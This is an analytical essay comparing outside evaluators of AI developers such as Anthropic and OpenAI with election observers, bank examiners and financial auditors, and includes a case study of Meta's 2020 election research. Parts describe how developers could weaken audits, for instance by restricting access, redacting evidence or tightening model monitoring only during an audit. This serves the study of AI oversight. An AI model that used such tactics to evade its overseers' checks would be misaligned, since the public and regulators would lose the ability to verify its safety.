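Opposition parties can make an election more dangerous for a ruler by uniting behind a single candidate. Marc Howard and Philip Roessler's *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (2006) uses statistics from many countries and a case study of Kenya to examine elections that led to a much less authoritarian government. It identifies opposition leaders' decision to form an alliance as a notable cause. Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, won in 1992 and 1997 with only about 36% and 40% of the vote because his opponents ran against each other. In 2002 most of them backed Mwai Kibaki, who beat Moi's chosen successor with 62%.

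An alliance that narrowly fails can leave its members worse off. According to *When you come at the king*, repression tends to increase and later elections tend to get worse when the opposition does exceptionally well without taking power. In Cambodia, the study's main case, a united opposition won 55 of the 123 seats in parliament in 2013. The supreme court dissolved the opposition party in 2017, and the ruling party took every seat the following year.

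AI evaluators could form an alliance by agreeing not to work below a common standard. A developer can replace one auditor who refuses its terms, but it would struggle to replace every credible one. However, Cambodia's experience suggests that a developer which had nearly lost control of its audits would have a strong reason to fund friendlier auditors before the next round.

### How Slobodan Milošević lost

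Serbia's opposition needed more than one election to defeat Slobodan Milošević, who had dominated the country since the late 1980s. In November 1996, opposition parties won local elections in Belgrade and other cities, and the authorities annulled many of the results. After weeks of protest, Milošević invited a delegation from the OSCE, which concluded that the opposition had won. He conceded in February 1997. The opposition alliance soon broke up, but its parties had gained city governments and local broadcasters that later helped them.

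In July 2000 Milošević changed the constitution so that he could run again for president of Yugoslavia, by then a federation of Serbia and Montenegro. He called the election for September 24, months before his term ended. This time 18 parties agreed on one candidate, the lawyer Vojislav Koštunica. A youth movement called Otpor covered the country with the slogan "He's finished". The European Union promised to lift sanctions if Milošević lost.

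The government kept most Western observers out, but opposition representatives at polling stations reported the local counts. The alliance quickly announced that Koštunica had won outright. The election commission put him just under 49%, which would have forced a runoff, but he refused to take part. Coal miners went on strike. On October 5, hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade, where protesters broke into the parliament and the state television building. Most police did not try to stop them. Milošević conceded the next day, and a revised official count gave Koštunica just over 50%.

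Milošević could not undo the defeat. The new authorities arrested him in 2001 and sent him to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, where he died before his trial ended.

Milošević's earlier concession had strengthened the people who later beat him, much as Lindberg would expect. But he had also lost several wars, and sanctions had damaged the economy. Venezuela's opposition had even better evidence of its victory in 2024, but it failed to take power because the army stayed loyal to the government. Proof of the result mattered in Serbia because people Milošević depended on were ready to act on it.

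In an AI company, those people would be senior engineers, investors and large customers. No audit is known to have turned them against a developer. The clearest change after an audit was OpenAI's wider monitoring of its training runs, and the company did not lose a product because of it. As of December 2026, the prediction that audits will sometimes bring a damaging defeat for the developer remained unconfirmed.

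### Linkage and leverage

Levitsky and Way distinguish two sources of outside pressure on a regime, leverage and linkage. Leverage is a government's dependence on Western countries, which determines how much those countries could hurt it by withholding aid, trade or recognition. Linkage is a country's ties to the West, such as trade, travel, education abroad and contacts between organisations. These ties give business leaders and officials inside the country something to lose if the ruler becomes an outcast.

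In their 2010 book, Levitsky and Way found that competitive authoritarian regimes with high linkage to the West became democracies. Where linkage was low, regimes with a well-organised state and ruling party stayed in place, while those with weak organisations were unstable but rarely became democracies.

The gains were not always permanent. By 2019, six of the 35 regimes they followed had become democratic and then slipped back.

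Linkage also stopped working when Western governments lost interest. When Guatemala's president tried to seize extra powers in 1993, powerful Guatemalans broke with him, partly because they feared losing American support. Years later, the United States stayed silent when President Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras won re-election in a vote with irregularities, and the Honduran elite saw little reason to abandon him. Nicaragua's government could resist pressure more easily because Venezuela gave it subsidised oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid.

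For an AI developer, leverage would be the share of its revenue, capital and legal permissions that depends on people who insist on audits. Linkage would include its staff's ties to universities, evaluators and other companies. An engineer who may want to work elsewhere in AI safety has a personal reason to care whether the employer treats auditors fairly. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that such ties can also put employees at risk. A large customer with no interest in audits could reduce a developer's dependence on people who insist on them, much as Venezuela's support made Nicaragua less dependent on Western donors.

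### Refusing an invitation

Observers have some leverage because they can stay away. Under the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which observer organisations endorsed at the United Nations in 2005, an organisation should not send a mission if its presence is likely to make a clearly undemocratic election look legitimate.

AI evaluators drew up comparable conditions in the letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on September 18, 2026.

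| Subject | Election observers (2005) | AI evaluators (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No funding or infrastructure from the host government | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the developer |
| Independence | The government does not interfere in the choice of individual observers | Developers do not own or govern the evaluator |
| Access | Every stage of the election and everyone involved | The same as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff |
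| Publication | Reports without interference | Findings and evidence, after a redaction process with a time limit and narrow grounds |
| Retaliation | No punishment of people who help the observers | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after a harsh report |

The evaluators' rules about money are looser than those for election observers. An election mission should not accept even practical support from the host government, whereas METR uses Anthropic's models free of charge and OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing. Some such support is hard to avoid, since nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. The evaluators ask for as much access as observers do. They also want several organisations to work at each company and publish their disagreements, which would make a lenient auditor easier to spot.

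When a monitor refuses a government's restrictions, the election can go ahead with only friendlier observers present, as happened in Russia's parliamentary election of September 2021. ODIHR had planned to send 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers, but Russia, citing the pandemic, allowed only 50. ODIHR replied that observers must be able to decide how many people they need, and it cancelled the mission.

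An observer's refusal puts pressure on a government only while the government wants the observer's endorsement. Refusal had worked better earlier, when ODIHR stayed away from Russia's elections in 2007 and 2008 because of similar restrictions and Russia then accepted its missions in 2011 and 2012. After the refusal in 2021, Russia did not invite ODIHR to the 2024 presidential election. By then Russia was at war with Ukraine and had little to gain from Western approval.

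OpenAI and Anthropic plainly still want the endorsement of respected evaluators, so evaluators might get better terms by refusing to work with them. Yet no evaluator appears to have publicly turned down a developer because its terms were too narrow. Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI with much less access than the minimum set out in the letter.

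They had signed as individuals, and Transluce was open about the gap. A short pilot may also be the only way to show that deeper access is safe. But if evaluators waive their minimum conditions whenever they get a promising offer, developers have little reason to meet those conditions.

AEF-1, the forum's formal standard, could make this harder to do. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used it. When evaluators document their terms under the same standard, readers can compare companies and see whether a second contract is better than the first. Evaluators could also announce, before a pilot begins, which restrictions would make them refuse a second one.

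### Rewards for being audited

Evaluators can refuse more easily if customers and investors also want a serious audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter rules for fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. If insurers could, developers would need separate cover for those risks, and an insurer might demand an audit before agreeing on a price.

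These rewards could also create demand for lenient auditors, since most buyers mainly want reassurance. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms that would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Many listed American companies had hired auditors voluntarily before the crash of 1929, and in the following years Congress required listed companies to publish audited accounts. Public supervision of the auditors came seventy years later, and companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

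Public alarm works faster than insurance or procurement, but it may not last. Altman made his pledge soon after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI's narrower programme followed two months later. A legal duty would depend less on whether people were still paying attention.

### What the law requires

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in February's *International AI Safety Report* that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The main rules and proposals differ greatly in the powers they give outsiders.

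| Rule or proposal | What it provides for outside examination |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and demand access |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign agree to use external evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, with no compulsory outside audit |
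| US voluntary framework | The government can examine leading models before release if developers agree |
| Amodei's November proposals | Outside testing and embedded evaluators would become compulsory |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a right of inspection. Under its timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. If a company's documents are not enough, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can examine the model or send independent experts whom the developer does not choose. It can also ask for source code and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is a weaker tool for examining a model that a developer keeps for its own staff.

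The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but they choose the evaluators. They can skip these tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

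American states have so far preferred disclosure. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to describe any part outsiders played in assessing a new model.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks and report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The law doesn't list outside auditors, so a California employee who takes a concern straight to METR has less protection under it than one who goes to the government. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

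The federal government has acted more forcefully than its written policy suggests. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that licensing was not required. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this licensing in practice.

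The US government evidently has great leverage over developers, but it has not used it to inform the public. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Independent auditors would be useful even if the government could inspect every model, because a government may have its own reasons for keeping the results secret.

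Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes furthest. It calls for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. According to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation for its own benefit.

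Sacks's objection is serious because Anthropic can afford to host a team of evaluators and a small rival might not be able to. Côte d'Ivoire's rules on candidates' parentage also looked neutral, but they kept out the ruler's main opponent. A law could reduce this danger by applying only to the largest companies, as SB 53 mostly does. It would also have to take the choice of auditors away from developers, because otherwise Anthropic would be asking the state to require an arrangement that Anthropic controls.

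### Growth and retreat since 2023

Auditors' access has grown much since OpenAI first invited outsiders to test GPT-4. In early 2025, METR was still complaining about how short its pre-release tests were. By autumn 2026, it had a team inside Anthropic whose conclusions the company could not veto. Evaluators have also become freer to publish the terms they work under.

Developers have also retreated, mostly from promises. OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and Anthropic stopped METR's check on how it divides computing power between safety and other work. Evaluators lost things they had expected but never had. The retreats still matter because they came while public interest was high and developers had the most to gain from being generous.

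This record only partly supports the prediction that audits will be as strong as outsiders demand. The largest promises followed the summer's incidents, but METR's pilot with four developers took place earlier, in February and March. Google, Meta and xAI also faced much of the same public concern but did not announce embedded teams. Differences between the companies, including what their staff and leaders wanted, must explain some of the variation. No one has yet seen what happens to access when outsiders lose interest.

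Repeating the audits has not by itself made the auditors independent. They have more experience and better contracts than in 2023, and they now have a shared standard. All of this would help them if a developer tried to go back to the old terms. But they still work by invitation. Under the laws in force in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could close their embedded programmes, and the evaluators would have no legal right to return.

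## How far a company resembles a regime

AI companies invite their auditors, much as autocracies invite election observers. Some differences between companies and governments make predictions drawn from elections less reliable, while others suggest that outsiders have even less influence over a developer than voters have in an unfair election.

### Differences that weaken the predictions

An election can remove a ruler, but even a very harsh audit gives nobody else control of the company. METR does not want to run Anthropic. Election observers do not want to govern either, but their reports are influential partly because an opposition is waiting to take office. A developer therefore has less to fear from an audit than an incumbent has from an election, and less reason to keep critical auditors out. This weakens the prediction that developers will admit only harmless auditors. It weakens the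 prediction of a damaging defeat even more, because that prediction is based on elections that opposition parties won.

A developer is also subject to a state that can give it orders. When the US government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, its order covered all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Anthropic's statement that it therefore had to "abruptly disable" the models. A government with such power could send its own examiners, and developers could not keep out the ones they feared. It could also force a company to act on a finding, though in this case the government cited national security, not an auditor's report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulatory authority "with teeth", whereas few autocrats ask for a stronger election commission. A company has a reason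 to want such regulation if it would bind competitors too.

Competition may also make developers more open. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" within days. If developers try to outdo each other this way, audits could become stronger than customers or governments demand. An auditor that examines several developers also depends less on each of them. METR examined four competing developers in its pilot, so it could have lost one and kept three.

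So far, the companies have competed mainly through promises. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that until at least October 5 both companies wanted strict control over publication, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. The companies wanted this control partly because they feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a competitor. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single company and have more reason to soften its verdicts.

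The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a plan for rival developers to do the testing. A rival resembles an opposition party's witness at a polling station because it has the skill to find a fault and a motive to report it. But two companies that test each other may go easy on each other, and neither will want to show a competitor its training methods.

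A ruler who orders ballot stuffing knows about it, but a developer may not know its own model's faults and so may want an auditor to find them. This makes deliberate displacement less likely and weakens part of the prediction that developers will suppress damaging evidence. Albert Ziegler, who leads a team at the security company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, told CNBC that evaluators can find risks the developer missed and make it take them into account when it decides, but have no veto, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). But a developer that wants to know about faults without the public finding out can hire a contractor who reports in private. Mexico's ruling party also wanted information, and used elections to learn where its support was weak.

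Some company secrets are also dangerous to publish, unlike an honest vote count. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors. A redaction is therefore weaker evidence of a cover-up than a missing tally sheet, which makes the prediction about damaging evidence harder to test. A person familiar with earlier dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Readers can then lose the best evidence even if everyone acts in good faith. To limit this problem, Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

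### Differences that make matters worse

Citizens can vote even in an unfair election, but the people whom an AI model might harm have no vote on whether a company trains it. Customers can switch to another developer more easily than citizens can leave an autocracy, but a satisfied customer has little reason to switch over a risk that falls mostly on other people. An unfavourable audit is therefore even less likely to bring down a company than an unfair election is to bring down a ruler.

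Qualified auditors are scarce too. Ghana's observer coalition could recruit thousands of people, whereas METR has a few dozen staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposals for governing frontier AI and found that most of the assessor institutions and measurement methods they relied on did not yet exist. Scarcity gives good evaluators some bargaining power, but it also gives developers an opportunity to fund new ones. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

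A company that pays to create a profession may influence how its members work. There is no sign that Anthropic wants lenient auditors, though, and without its money there might be fewer auditors. According to Stan, Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms need Anthropic's approval for their reports while they learn how its models work. They may therefore learn to be careful, because Anthropic can see how they behave before they gain that freedom.

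AI auditors have no independent count like the one observers made in the Philippines in 1986, so if they doubt a developer's records, they usually have nothing else to check them against. Apollo Research warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A second team repeating a test on the same model would be the closest thing to a recount.

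### The Facebook and Instagram election study

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had tried a similar arrangement in 2020, when its researchers began working with outside academics to study how the platforms affected that year's US election. The academics proposed the questions and the study designs. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academic lead authors had the final say over the papers. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described them as having "full operational and intellectual independence".

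The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read drafts and emails. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it had "independence by permission". He did not think the project should be a model for later work with companies.

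Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about the reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics had declined to become temporary Meta employees, so they could not handle users' raw data. Instead, they checked the code and watched over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran analyses. Meta also refused to let them invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation.

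Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One academic team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of its members regretted not having such data, and a Meta researcher replied that the team could have used it. Another team turned out to be working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

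Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first and expected them to show the smallest effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but waited after the academics protested.

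The study gives mixed evidence for the prediction that companies admit only harmless examiners. Some of the academics had long criticized social media companies. But the team came from scholars with ties to an earlier data-sharing project, and Wagner said one could argue that Meta had already vetted them.

The academics had more freedom to publish than AI auditors had in 2026. Meta could not redact their conclusions, and managers outside the research team were supposed to see the results only a few weeks before publication. METR has much more direct access to Anthropic's systems than the academics had to Meta's, but Anthropic can redact METR's evidence. No AI audit appears to have had an observer like Wagner, who could report on both the company and the people studying it.

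The research was also slow. Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six papers up to December 2024, though the teams had planned 17. An AI audit that took four years would describe models that few people still used.

### A news feed that changed during the study

One of the first papers compared Facebook's usual news feed, in which an algorithm orders posts, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, so the algorithm seemed to protect against misinformation.

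Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithmic feed during the experiment, which the paper on the experiment had not reported. Meta called these "break-glass" measures and intended them to reduce false claims of voter fraud after the election. Using another Meta dataset, the researchers found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

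A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could matter. If the newest-first feed scores 100 for untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed scores about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic score by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 41% to about 22%. The real figure could be quite different, because the two studies measured untrustworthy content in different ways and over different periods.

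Courthouse News reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* it had been open about the measures. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Both accounts could be true. The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might produce different results, but it did not mention that the system had changed partway through the study.

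Nothing in this evidence suggests that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, but Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could do so if it knew researchers were watching. Some Facebook employees claimed that Meta later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth. If a problem eased only during an examination and then returned, that would be displacement in time.

A developer could similarly monitor its models more closely during a six-week audit and relax afterwards. The academics in the Meta study had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed. An AI auditor could ask for a log of every change to the models and safeguards during an audit, then check later whether the improvements had lasted.

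### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Amodei cited bank supervision as his precedent for embedded evaluators. At large American banks, government examiners work on site and have access to internal systems and staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, said they can also order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网, Hill thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

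Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision. Hill conceded that examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses and that people often accuse them after a crisis of being too close to the banks. Governments can also restrict their own examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank.

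Brundage and colleagues draw more on financial auditing. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, but the law requires listed companies to be audited, and the auditors work to shared standards. Accounts cover a year that has ended, but AI systems keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about one may become misleading within days or weeks. They want such conclusions to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

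| | Bank examiner | Financial auditor | Election observer | AI auditor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the company or government admits them | Law | Law, for listed companies | Invitation | Invitation |
| Who chooses them | Regulator | Company | Host government decides whom to admit | Developer |
| What they judge against | Banking rules | Accounting standards | Election law and international standards | No agreed standard |
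| What the public sees | Usually little | A formal opinion | A detailed report | A report, often with redactions |
| Strongest response to a problem | Order changes or close the bank | Refuse to approve the accounts | Publish or withdraw | Publish, or disclose that the developer prevented it |

The work of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce in 2026 most resembled election observation. Like election observers, they worked by invitation, could not give orders and relied on publicity. Apollo complained about OpenAI's limits much as an election mission complains about restrictions on its observers. A financial auditor with the same problem would be more likely to qualify the opinion or resign.

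Financial auditing is a better comparison than elections for Accenture's paid work, disputes over trade secrets, and OpenAI's response after outsiders found gaps in its monitoring. A company may repair weak accounting controls because it wants them to work, and OpenAI had a similar interest in monitoring its own models. An incumbent responsible for ballot stuffing has no such interest in stopping it.

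The comparison with bank supervision explains the least. Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and system access like those bank examiners get, but no embedded evaluator had a bank supervisor's power to order changes.

The Meta study is the best guide to what can go wrong even when a company keeps its promises about publication. Meta did not censor the academics, but they depended on its staff to tell them what data existed and what had changed. Likewise, the employees OpenAI has approved to speak with Apollo may answer every question truthfully without mentioning a problem Apollo did not know to ask about.
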